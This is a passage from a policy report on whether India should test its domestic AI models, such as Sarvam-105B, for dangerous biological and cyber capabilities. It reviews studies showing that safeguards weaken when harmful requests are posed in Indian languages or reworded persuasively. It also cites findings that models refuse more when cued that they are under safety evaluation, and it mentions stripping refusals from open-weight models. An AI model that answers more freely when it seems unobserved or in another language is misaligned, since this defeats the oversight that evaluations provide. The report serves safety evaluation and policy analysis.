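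But a test published three weeks after release cannot affect the decision to release. It can only warn defenders and inform the next decision. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights within eleven days. In that interval, the two institutes found that the model completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and a human expert would have needed about 20 hours. Moonshot AI could have acted on this result before publishing the weights. Sarvam AI already runs an online service, so it could easily allow a similar interval.

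The freedom to test a model is also of little use if nobody tests it. The weights of Sarvam-105B and EKA-1 are public, but no outside body appears to have published a biological or cyber capability test of either model. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the most cyber-capable open model, which is a sensible use of a limited budget. By the same logic, foreign institutes will probably ignore Sarvam-105B and EKA-1 until an Indian model gets close to the lead. Until then, someone in India will probably have to do any testing of Indian models.

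## The case from weak safeguards in Indian languages

Developers do most of their safety training in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Tamil or Bengali. Indian companies build their models for people who use those languages. If a model's safeguards are weakest in the languages it is meant for, that looks like a reason to test it for dangerous capabilities, however far it is behind the frontier.

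The premise is mostly right, although the best data on an Indian model show only a small gap between English and Indian languages. The conclusion is harder to support, because a failed refusal doesn't show that the model's help is useful. The evidence therefore supports refusal tests of hosted services such as Sarvam AI's assistant, Indus, much more directly than it supports tests of biological or cyber capability. The best reply is that people who read no English may have worse alternatives, so a model fluent in their language could help them more than its general scores suggest.

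### Why refusals may not carry over

The worry began with foreign models. *Safer in Translation?* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave more unsafe answers when harmful requests came in languages other than English. The effect was largest in "low-resource" languages, which have little digital text to train on. Odia and Punjabi are low-resource in this sense, though each has tens of millions of speakers.

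When a model answers a harmful request in a lower-resource language, it may not understand that the request is harmful, or it may understand and still not refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) supports the second explanation. The paper examines the numbers that models compute internally while reading a request. In lower-resource languages, these numbers still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the model seldom refused. The signal was weaker than in languages with plenty of text, which may be why it often didn't trigger a refusal.

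If models failed to refuse only because they could not understand the question, their answers would probably be useless. The finding suggests that they often understand it well enough to recognise the danger. But recognising that a question is about a nerve agent is much easier than answering it correctly.

### Refusals of plain requests

The most useful study for India is *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, October 2026). It gave four models the same 199 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. The requests came from a public collection by AI4Bharat, and Claude Opus translated them. A fifth model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table shows how often each model refused when it had no hint that it was being tested.

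| Harmful requests refused, % | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 82.4 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 71.9 | 79.9 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 80.9 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 64.8 | 66.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 75.9 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 59.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 |

The two Qwen models had clearly weaker safeguards in Indian languages than in English, at least in the three southern languages. Qwen3-32B complied with 19% of the requests in English and 36% in Kannada. Sarvam-M, the only Indian model in the study, refused an average of 79% of requests across the five Indian languages, about three points below its English rate. With 199 requests, chance could account for much of that gap.

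Gemma-3-27B refused harmful requests more often in every Indian language than in English, but its very high refusal rates in Telugu and Kannada partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. It also refused 12.5% and 14.5% of harmless requests in those languages, compared with 1% in English. Refusal rates in Telugu are also probably somewhat lower than the table suggests. A native speaker checked a sample of the judge's labels and disagreed with about a fifth of them, in every case seeing compliance where the judge had recorded a refusal, though four requests caused most of the disagreements.

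A smaller experiment, reported in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), found a clearer gap. It tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on requests from a standard collection of harmful behaviours. The researchers excluded a group of requests that turned out to measure capability rather than safety, leaving 75. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, seven in Hindi and eight in Bengali. Across five non-English languages, three of them from outside India, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3%). Some of those may reflect errors by the translation software or by the program that labelled the answers. The gap is also smaller than the one researchers measured on GPT-4 in late 2023, so multilingual safety training has probably helped.

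*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using human reviewers, whose judgement overrode the automatic grader's. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. The gap varied by type of harm, and resistance to jailbreaks was weakest.

### When the user tries harder

Plain requests are an easy test, since people who want something harmful can reword their question. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on six persuasive versions of each of 300 harmful requests, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Another model scored every answer on a five-point scale, and the two worst grades counted as harmful.

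| Harmful answers to reworded requests, % | Hindi | Bengali | Marathi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 68.7 | 74.7 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 75.3 | 81.7 | 74.6 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3-Nanda-10B | 68.3 | 26.1 | 37.7 | 23.2 |

Averaged over the five models, the rate was 66% both in English and across the four Indian languages, so a persistent user gained almost nothing by switching out of English. The gap was wide for plain requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 27% of them in English and to more than 60% in Marathi and Punjabi, and the Gemma and Qwen models showed similar trends. Mondal and colleagues left Sarvam-M out of the comparison of plain requests.

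So the language gap matters mainly for people who simply ask. It is less relevant to the most serious risks, because someone planning a biological attack would presumably not give up after one refusal.

The absolute rates are probably inflated. The 300 requests include political lobbying and tailored financial advice, which break the developers' usage policies but have little to do with weapons. Human reviewers also labelled 67% of a sample of answers harmful, compared with the grading model's 73%. Still, Sarvam-M gave harmful answers to about 79% of the reworded requests about malware, which is a poor result for any company's safety training.

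Llama-3-Nanda-10B, a version of Llama trained mainly on Hindi and English, gave harmful answers more than twice as often in Hindi as in Bengali or Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues suggest that fluency explains such differences, because a model that writes a language badly tends to give short or muddled answers that don't count as harmful. If they are right, improving a model's Punjabi may also make it more dangerous in Punjabi unless the developer improves its safeguards at the same time. This concern applies to BharatGen, whose Param2 model covers 22 Indian languages.

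### Two large benchmarks that are easy to misread

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten foreign models on 500 prompts in each of twelve South Asian languages. The prompts covered subjects including caste, religion, politics and health, and about a tenth asked for harmful instructions. Native speakers translated the prompts, and GPT-4o classified the 60,000 answers. The share classified as unsafe ranged from 1% for Grok-3 to 49.5% for Qwen 1.5, an old model with 7 billion parameters. It was 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini.

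The benchmark's best-known figure is that answers to the same prompt received the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time. This makes the inconsistency look worse than it is, because a single different label counts as disagreement. If the answer in each language independently had an 84% chance of receiving the model's usual label, all twelve would receive it only about 12% of the time (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12).

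An answer could also be rated "unsafe" without being dangerous, because the grading instructions counted wrong or misleading answers as unsafe. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, yet GPT-4o rated only 4.6% of Qwen 1.5's answers as safe. The model must therefore have failed on most of the harmless prompts too, and many of its unsafe answers were probably just wrong or misleading.

The second benchmark is larger and even harder to interpret. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested twelve models on 45,216 prompts in twelve languages. Most of the prompts are harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text, with adversarial instructions added, and a model "fails" if it does the task instead of refusing. Sarvam 1 Base, the only Indian model tested, failed 96% of the time when it had to answer in a fixed format, and GPT-4o failed 51% of the time. These figures show how the models react to adversarial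 instructions, but they don't show that either model gave dangerous help.

The most novel result is that failure rates varied with script. Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters rather than in the native script. In the fixed format, the average failure rate was 75.5% for native script, 41.6% for romanised text and 48.8% for a mixture. Testing a model only in Devanagari or only in Latin letters could therefore give a misleading result. It is less clear that romanised text is safer in practice, because the difference comes from harmless tasks and may partly reflect models failing to understand the text.

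A small part of *IndicJR* concerns this report's subject, with harmful requests about chemical synthesis, biological hazards and breaking into computers. With free-form answers, GPT-4o failed to refuse 12% of these requests, Sarvam 1 Base 18% and Llama 3.3 21%. But there were only 60 requests, five per language, so GPT-4o and Sarvam 1 Base differ by about four answers. In the fixed format, which had 1,800 such requests, an automatic detector flagged 39% of Sarvam 1 Base's answers, against 2% or less for most of the other models. The detector looked for unsafe vocabulary and for marker words attached to each request, so it may have flagged answers that only repeated the question. Sarvam 1 Base is also a poor guide to Sarvam AI's current products, because it has only 2 billion parameters and "base" normally means that the developer has not yet trained a model to follow instructions or refuse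 them.

### The Indian models in these studies

| Study | Indian languages tested | Models | Indian model included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada | 4 | Sarvam-M |
| Mondal and colleagues | Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Punjabi | 5 in the main test | Sarvam-M |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, *IndicJR* | 12 South Asian languages | 12 | Sarvam 1 Base |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, *IndicSafe* | 12 South Asian languages | 10 | None |
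| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | Hindi, Bengali | 1 | None |

None of these studies tested Sarvam-105B, Sarvam-30B or Param2. The only Indian model in the government's own *Inspect India Evals* was also Sarvam-M.

Sarvam-M's results may not carry over to the newer models. Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M by further training a model from the French company Mistral, but trained Sarvam-105B from scratch. The small gap between English and Indian languages in Sarvam-M may be partly due to Mistral's work, and Sarvam-105B could be better or worse. Refusal rates for the newer models would settle this, but Sarvam AI has not published any.

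### From a failed refusal to real danger

If Sarvam-105B does refuse less often in Telugu than in English, the added danger depends on the quality of the answers it then gives. Dombrowski and colleagues combined the two crudely, by multiplying compliance rate by accuracy.

Sarvam-M answered 17.6% of harmful requests in English and 23.1% in Telugu. If its Telugu answers were less than about 76% as accurate as its English ones (17.6 ÷ 23.1), Telugu users would on average get less help with harmful requests than English users. For Qwen3-32B, whose refusals were much weaker in Kannada, the threshold is about 53%. Nobody has published the accuracy figures needed to tell whether either model falls below its threshold.

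Some evidence suggests that answer quality does drop. In a small test with Punjabi requests about illegal activity, Mondal and colleagues found harmful answers 69% of the time when models chose which language to answer in and 82% when they answered in English. The models apparently had harmful information that they could not express as well in Punjabi. A low rate of harmful answers in a language can therefore reflect weak ability rather than good safeguards, but an Indian model that writes better Punjabi would express more of the harmful information it has.

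Weak refusals are also poor evidence of marginal risk if stronger foreign models have the same fault. On reworded requests about physical harm in four Indian languages, Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers 47% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 46%. But the low unsafe rates of Grok-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 in *IndicSafe* suggest that the best hosted models of 2025 had fairly good safeguards in Indian languages. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. If those models are also hard to misuse in Hindi, a weaker Indian service that answers freely could be an easier source of harmful help for someone who relies on hosted assistants.

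Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals in any language, so how well GLM-5.3 or Sarvam-105B refuses in Tamil makes little difference to a determined attacker. For that attacker, the comparison depends on how much information each model can provide and how well it can explain it. Perfect Tamil refusals in Sarvam-105B would still have some value, because they would protect against careless and impulsive users who run the published model unaltered.

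### What the finding does support

The evidence is most relevant to hosted services. Refusals protect people on Indus because Sarvam AI controls the model and users cannot retrain it. If the assistant refuses to help with bank fraud in English but not in Marathi, the company can find and fix the defect. It already has a reason to look for such defects because many of its users prefer Indian languages.

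The test has to resemble ordinary use. Garg and colleagues mainly studied whether models behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested. Adding a note that the models were in a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 percentage points in Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. Sarvam-M's average refusal rate in the five Indian languages rose from 79% to 90%. With the note, refusal rates in Indian languages were level with those in English overall, so a test that included it would have missed the gap between them.

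Few testers would put such a note in a prompt, and the experiment does not show how often models recognise a test without one. A milder hint also increased refusals, which were 4.6 points higher when a note mentioned review by a safety team than when it mentioned logging for service quality. The explicit note also raised refusals of harmless requests in Indian languages from 6.9% to 11.3%, so part of the effect was just extra caution.

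A hosted service can also add a separate filter that checks requests and answers. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) adapted a small Google model for this purpose in ten Indian languages and English. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number where 1 is perfect, was about 0.88. Scores for English and the Indian languages differed by only about 0.01, which suggests that developers can close much of the language gap if they train for it. The filter was built on two ageing graphics cards, so cost is a weak reason for not building one.

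The filter is not ready to be a service's only protection, though. On XSTest, a set of prompts designed to test both whether a filter misses unsafe prompts and whether it blocks harmless ones, it let through about 41% of the unsafe prompts. Bramhecha and colleagues report that it blocked none of the harmless prompts, but their percentages fit a test with 449 unsafe prompts and a single harmless one, so that result provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

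### Is the baseline lower in Tamil?

Even if all this is true, the best argument for capability testing is that an attacker who reads only Tamil may not already have a better tool. The case against testing assumes that attackers do. GLM-5.3 could far outperform Sarvam-105B on knowledge in English and still be less useful to this person if its explanations in Tamil are poor. An Indian model would then add real capability for millions of people, even though it added none for English speakers, and a comparison of English benchmark scores would not show this.

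This is a serious argument, and it would apply even if every Indian model refused perfectly in every language. It depends on how well foreign models work in Indian languages, and most of the evidence is against it. Small foreign models did much better than Sarvam-30B and EKA-1 on the MILU exam. In the study by Garg and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download, read answers in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Kannada well enough to agree closely with native speakers about refusals, though not in Telugu. In *IndicSafe*, only 3% of Grok-3's answers across the twelve languages were vague or unclear, compared with 30% of Qwen 1.5's. Stronger foreign models therefore seem to work reasonably well, and the worst results come from small, old ones.

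A Tamil speaker can also use a free translator to question a foreign model in English and translate the answer back. Mondal and colleagues had native speakers rate 50 sentences per language that Google Translate had produced from English, and the average score for preserving meaning was 4.87 out of 5. Those sentences were single requests, and a long laboratory procedure would be harder to translate because one wrong quantity could ruin it. Even so, the realistic baseline for this person is a foreign model, used directly or through a translator, whichever works better. That baseline is much higher than having nothing.

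It is also unclear who these attackers would be. Scientific papers, laboratory suppliers' instructions and most programming tools are in English, so someone who can't read English would face many obstacles that a fluent chatbot doesn't remove. A good enough chatbot might remove some of them, for example by explaining an English paper in Tamil, but foreign models can do that too.

The argument is stronger for phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, because the victim's language matters whatever language the criminal reads. A slightly odd translation can reveal a fraud, and Sarvam AI's own comparison of answers suggests that Sarvam-105B writes Indian languages well. If an Indian model adds to cyber risk today, it is more likely to do so by writing natural-sounding messages in Marathi or Odia than by writing new attack code. Ordinary cyber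 benchmarks would not detect this because they concern software flaws.

For technical knowledge, a fairly simple comparison would settle the matter. Testers could take harmless questions about biology and computer security, have specialists translate them into a few Indian languages, and compare three ways of answering them:

| Route | What the user would do |
|---|---|
| Indian model, used directly | Ask Sarvam-105B in Tamil |
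| Foreign model, used directly | Ask the best open model of similar size in Tamil |
| Foreign model through a translator | Translate the question into English, ask the same foreign model, translate the answer back |

All the models would need to run without refusals, and bilingual specialists would need to grade at least some long answers, because multiple-choice questions don't show whether an explanation is usable. If Sarvam-105B clearly beat both foreign routes, the baseline would be lower in Tamil, and India would have a reason to test its models, one that no foreign institute is likely to act on. If either foreign route did as well, the language argument would add little to the case for capability testing.

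The second result seems more likely for biology and computer security, given the scores on MILU, but nobody appears to have published this comparison. The comparison would need more questions than the ministry's pilot used. With 1,000 questions per route and scores around 60%, a five-point difference would be a little over twice its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it, whereas with 100 questions per route it easily could.

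## The case from larger and more specialised models to come

Even if a test showed that Sarvam-105B adds nothing to what attackers already have, the result would not cover Sarvam AI's next model. The company is building one with more than a trillion parameters and hopes to finish it by about the end of January 2027. Indian developers now have more money and can rent more chips than when they trained today's models, and the government reportedly wants two of them to work on cyber defence. The gap between Indian models and the frontier in 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to later releases.

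The prospect of larger and more specialised models is probably the best reason for India to prepare for dangerous-capability testing, though it is a weaker reason to test the models India already has. Larger general models will probably still trail the best foreign open models, because those are improving too. The case for testing specialised models is stronger, since a model can be behind in almost everything and still be very good at finding software flaws.

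### How much computing the next model could use

A common rule of thumb gives the computation needed to train a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to correct it. Sarvam-105B has 10.3 billion active parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.4 × 10²³ operations, excluding reinforcement learning and failed experiments. At launch, ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026) reported 9 billion active parameters, which would lower the estimate to 6.5 × 10²³.

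The government plans to buy much more computing power than that. The New Indian Express reported that on 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, put the government's demand at 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) and said the first tender would be for 5,000. The ministry wants a five-year supply agreement. Sarvam AI trained its models on Nvidia's H100 chip, which can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. A well-run training job might get 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each chip.

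| Training run | Calculation | Operations | Compared with Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ | 0.3 times |
| Sarvam-105B | 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ | 1 |
| 5,000 H100s for 90 days | 5,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million seconds | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 21 times |
| 10,000 H100s for 90 days | twice the row above | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 42 times |

A three-month run on all 5,000 chips would just exceed 10²⁵ operations, the level at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But no Indian developer is likely to get all the chips for that long. The IndiaAI Mission has approved 20 models from twelve teams, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026), and government departments also need chips to run the finished models. If the twelve teams shared the chips equally, each could do about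 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, less than twice the number used to train Sarvam-105B.

Sarvam AI's experience is another reason to treat the larger figure as an upper limit. The government planned to give the company 4,000 GPUs for six months, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI to Build India’s First Homegrown GenAI Platform in Six Months*, and Sarvam ended up using 4,096 H100s, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026). On the same assumptions, 4,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in six months. The main training of both Sarvam models took about 10²⁴ in total, or 4% of that. Some of the rest presumably went to experiments, failed runs and later training, and the company may not have had every chip for the full period. A second attempt should waste less, but if the next developer also used only 4% of its available compute for the final run, 5,000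 chips for 90 days would give its model no more training compute than Sarvam-105B had.

Developers can also get chips outside the tender. The government had already arranged access to 19,000 GPUs in 2025, 13,000 of them H100s (*India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*). Yotta, which supplied Sarvam AI's chips, plans to order 50,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, both newer than the H100 (Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026)). Indian developers may have to compete for such chips, because the mission's suppliers are likely to sell capacity abroad as well (Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026)). But a developer with enough money could probably rent what it needs.

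Sarvam AI may now have enough money to train a larger model. It raised $234 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, including $150 million from the IT services company HCLTech, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam Unveils New AI Models, Hires Former xAI Researcher Devendra Chaplot* lists frontier research and computing among the uses for the funding. Running 5,000 GPUs for 90 days, or 10.8 million GPU-hours, would cost about $22 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, less than a tenth of the June funding.

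Das (2026) reports in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* that, by late October, Sarvam AI had received $345 million of the $399 million invested in Indian-language AI start-ups that year. If any private Indian company trains a much larger model soon, it will probably be Sarvam. This concentration makes preparation easier, because testers would have only a few developers to watch.

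### What developers have promised

Sarvam AI announced its trillion-parameter model in May 2026 and expected to finish it within nine months, according to The Mainstream's *Sarvam AI plans India's first 1-trillion-parameter AI model* (2026). At the company's developer conference in late July, co-founder Pratyush Kumar said it would take another six months, which implies almost the same date. He said the company was training the model from scratch to compete in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. Two of those four fields matter most for dangerous capabilities.

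Sarvam AI's planned trillion-parameter model would probably be a smaller step up from Sarvam-105B than its size suggests. The company does not appear to have said how many of the parameters will be active. Inkling, an American model of about the same size, uses 41 billion per token. If the new model did too, and was trained on 12 trillion tokens like Sarvam-105B, it would need about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is four times as many as Sarvam-105B, although the new model would have roughly ten times the total parameters. Sarvam AI's 4,096 H100s could do that in about three weeks. The company therefore easily has enough computing power for the plan, but that alone would not make the model competitive with the frontier. The core group building its language models has about 15 people, according to Business Today.

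The sizes and dates that Indian developers announce for their models have been unreliable. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI to build a model with 70 billion parameters, which was supposed to take about six months. It took about eleven, although the model Sarvam AI released was larger than planned. Soket AI was going to build an open model with 120 billion parameters for uses including healthcare and defence, according to Outlook Business' *Gan AI, Gnan AI, Soket AI Selected by Govt*. Its EKA-1 has 26.3 billion, though Soket AI may yet build the larger model.

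Official statements are no better a guide to the gap. An unnamed official told Business Standard in November that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. That figure means little without a named test, because the gap varies by test. Sarvam-105B's March score on the MMLU-Pro exam is 89% of the best frontier score in Agarwal and Jain's survey, but its score on BrowseComp, which tests web search, is only 54% of the best.

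### The request for cyber-defence models

Specialised training can change a model's abilities in one field much faster than general progress would. It did so for GLM-5.3, though OpenAI's extra cyber training barely improved gpt-oss-120B. A developer that sets out to build a cyber model is at least trying to produce the ability that dangerous-capability tests measure.

The Indian government has a strong motive to want one. Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. In June the United States imposed export controls on its successor, Mythos 5, and on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Less than two weeks later it restored access to more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions, as Lalitagauri Kulkarni recounts in Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to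 institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026). India's banks and telephone networks run on software that such models can attack, so the episode was a good argument for India to have its own.

On 13 July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said India was negotiating with the American authorities and Anthropic for access to Mythos. Meanwhile CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, had set up an isolated "war room" where it used other models to find and fix software flaws. Officials estimated that these models had 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

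The next day, Angel One's *Indian Government Working with Sarvam and BharatGen for Mythos-like AI Models* (2026) reported that the government had asked the two developers to refine their existing models until they matched Mythos. Angel One, a stockbroker, was summarising the original report in The Economic Times. Its summary gives no budget, deadline or test that the models would have to pass. *India Advances Sovereign AI Vision with Homegrown Frontier Models for Cybersecurity*, from ICAI, the national institute of chartered accountants, gives a similar account and says the government has confirmed the work. Krishnan's remarks, as IANS reported them, don't mention it. The government probably did make some such request, since Kumar listed cybersecurity among the new model's aims two weeks later, but the terms are unclear.

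Sarvam-105B scored 1.5% on the command-line test TerminalBench Hard in April, so matching Mythos by refining it or the 17-billion-parameter Param2 seems close to impossible. Refining them could more plausibly produce a model that is far behind Mythos but much better at security work than anything India has now. Whether that model would add risk depends on the open models that attackers can already use. Angel One's report of a mix of open-source models suggests that CERT-In's substitutes included openly available ones. If so, attackers also have a good share of what Mythos can do.

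Where the model runs also matters. According to Angel One, officials want the cyber-defence models on isolated, government-run computers. Outsiders could not download such a model, so most of the argument about open release would not apply, and the main dangers would be theft and misuse by insiders. That argument could still apply to the trillion-parameter model. Sarvam AI does not appear to have said whether it will publish that model's weights, but it published those of both its 2026 models. Training data and methods from the government project could also improve the company's public models, unless the contract forbids it.

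Cost is hardly an objection to testing a cyber-defence model. The developer has to measure how well the model finds flaws anyway, because that is its purpose, and the same score shows how much it could help an attacker. Sarvam AI and BharatGen would therefore already have most of the results. They would only need to compare them with the best open model and show them to someone outside the company.

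CERT-In has since obtained access to Mythos for controlled tests on limited data, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. This makes an Indian substitute less urgent, but India still has a motive to build one because the United States could restrict access again.

Military work is pushing the same developers towards specialised systems. In October 2026 Sarvam AI signed a five-year agreement to build AI applications for the armed forces' operations, training and decision-making, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). It already had a product line for high-security customers, Chanakya, which it calls "dual use", meaning that both businesses and defence bodies can use it, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI unveils ‘Chanakya’ vertical for critical,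 high-security AI needs*. In arms control the same phrase refers to technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, so the label alone is not evidence of a dangerous capability. Kanchwala's *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board* reports that BharatGen appointed two retired deputy chiefs of the armed forces to its advisory board in November but has not said whether it works on defence.

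Customers may specialise some models themselves. In July Sarvam AI launched a platform on which banks, government bodies and start-ups can adapt its models, including new ones with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, according to ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). Most customers will presumably build tools such as customer-service assistants. But a security company could train a model on attack code, and a test of the original model would not cover the adapted version.

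### Kumar's remarks

The developer most likely to build these models has described the danger more strongly than most Indian officials have. At a media conference on 26 September 2026, Kumar said of AI, "This is a weapon system now." He expected its immediate consequence to be use by "rogue players" and said India needed "a defence layer", according to Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*. He wanted India to speed up its work on AI, but warned that things could "go the other way if not regulated".

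Kumar was talking about AI in general, and the most capable systems are foreign, so it would be unfair to read his words as an admission about Sarvam-105B. His position is also coherent, because if rogue actors are going to have such tools, defenders need them too. But someone who believes AI can be a weapon and is training a model to be competitive in cybersecurity has good reason to find out how well that model would work as a weapon. Free Press Journal's account includes no commitment from him to run such a test.

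### Science and health models

Biology would be the more worrying specialisation, because a single successful misuse could do great harm. Three of the mission's twelve teams work on science or health, but none appears to be building anything aimed at hazardous biology.

| Team | Field | Closeness to hazardous biology |
|---|---|---|
| ZenteiQ | Science and engineering | Some general scientific knowledge, but the released models are very small |
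| Shodh AI | Discovery of new materials | Little biology; some overlap with chemistry |
| IntelliHealth | Reading EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity | Very little |

ZenteiQ's Dhīr models come closest, because their intended uses include science and research, according to Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026). With 2 and 5 billion parameters, they probably contain much less information about pathogens than open models that anyone can already download. Shodh AI was still working on its model in November, when an official told Business Standard that the remaining releases would take 12 to 15 months.

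These judgements depend on what the teams say they are building, since no Indian model had a published score on the biology tests in Agarwal and Jain's survey. The judgements are still fairly safe. Reading an EEG is almost unrelated to growing a virus, and a health model that lists the symptoms of anthrax gives information found in any medical textbook. The judgements would change if an Indian team trained a model on the genomes of dangerous pathogens, or to design proteins or plan virology experiments. The stated aims of Sarvam AI's trillion-parameter model include scientific research, so for biology it deserves more attention than any of these three.

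### Testing weak models for practice

Testing today's models would also give India's testers practice, which is useful even if those models aren't dangerous. A tester has to build a secure environment, remove a model's refusals without damaging the model, get its best performance and judge whether a long answer would work in practice. People learn these skills mostly by doing the job. If India waits for a dangerous model before it starts testing, its testers will make beginners' mistakes when mistakes matter most.

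CERT-In has already acted on similar reasoning. Krishnan called the war room a "dry run" that would have systems and procedures ready for when Mythos became available. Using a model to find software flaws requires much of the same equipment and many of the same skills as measuring what the model can do, though the two tasks are different. CERT-In may therefore have some of the staff that a cyber capability test would need, which matters while the planned IndiaAI Safety Institute has no formal legal basis.

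Several Indian commentators want the country to build this kind of expertise. Kulkarni argues that India needs institutions that can assess frontier models and decide when they are safe enough for Indian conditions. She starts from a warning by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, which now treats AI as a new kind of operational risk to the financial system. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in Hindustan Times, makes a more political argument, that delay would let outsiders settle what counts as safe AI in poorer countries, leaving India to work with standards it had no part in writing.

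Both are good arguments for a working institute, but Kulkarni's concerns foreign frontier models, and neither is specifically a case for testing Sarvam-105B. For practice alone, a stronger model is better. If a tester finds a way of prompting that doubles a model's success rate on 100 hacking tasks from 20% to 40%, the improvement is about three times its standard error, and the tester can be fairly confident that the method works. If the rate goes from 1.5% to 3%, the model has solved only one or two more tasks, which could easily be luck. Someone who practised only on a model that fails nearly every task would learn how to run a test but not much about elicitation.

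Indian testers could practise instead on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Both have open weights, and the British and American institutes have published results for them. An Indian team could check its methods by running the same tests and comparing scores, since much lower scores would mean it had done something wrong. This check isn't possible with Indian models, because nobody has published results for them.

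Testing Indian models would give testers practice in working with a developer before release. A foreign company has little reason to give an untried Indian team early access, whereas Sarvam AI has received government chips and could let testers in early enough to act on their findings. The two sides would have to agree on who sees the results, how long testing may take and what happens if the developer disagrees, which would be much easier with a model that is probably harmless. A sensible first exercise would therefore be to test Sarvam-105B alongside a well-studied foreign model, a comparison that is also needed to measure marginal risk.

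### If the frontier keeps moving

The obvious objection is that foreign models will improve too. Suppose the best closed models acquire a dangerous cyber ability in January 2027. If open foreign models follow six or seven months later, attackers can download one with that ability by August. If general Indian models trail the closed frontier by eighteen months, they acquire the ability in July 2028, when attackers have had it for almost a year. If these lags stay constant, Indian models will eventually reach every level of danger that foreign models have reached, but will add almost no risk each time.

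The compute figures give this objection some support. If the leading developers increased their training compute fourfold each year and India took two years to achieve a 21-fold increase, theirs would have grown 16-fold in the meantime, and India's relative position would have improved by only about 30%. Sarvam AI also seems to be competing mostly with cheaper models. According to Kanchwala, it compares its November update with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter products. That is respectable progress since March, but it gives little reason to expect Sarvam AI to overtake the best open models soon.

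The objection is therefore mostly right for general-purpose models, as long as foreign developers keep publishing their weights. It is much weaker for specialised models, because a lag in overall ability is an average across many fields. A developer that put most of its later training into cybersecurity could be eighteen months behind the frontier overall but only six months behind in cybersecurity, which would put it level with the best open models in that field.

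### Waiting for a trigger

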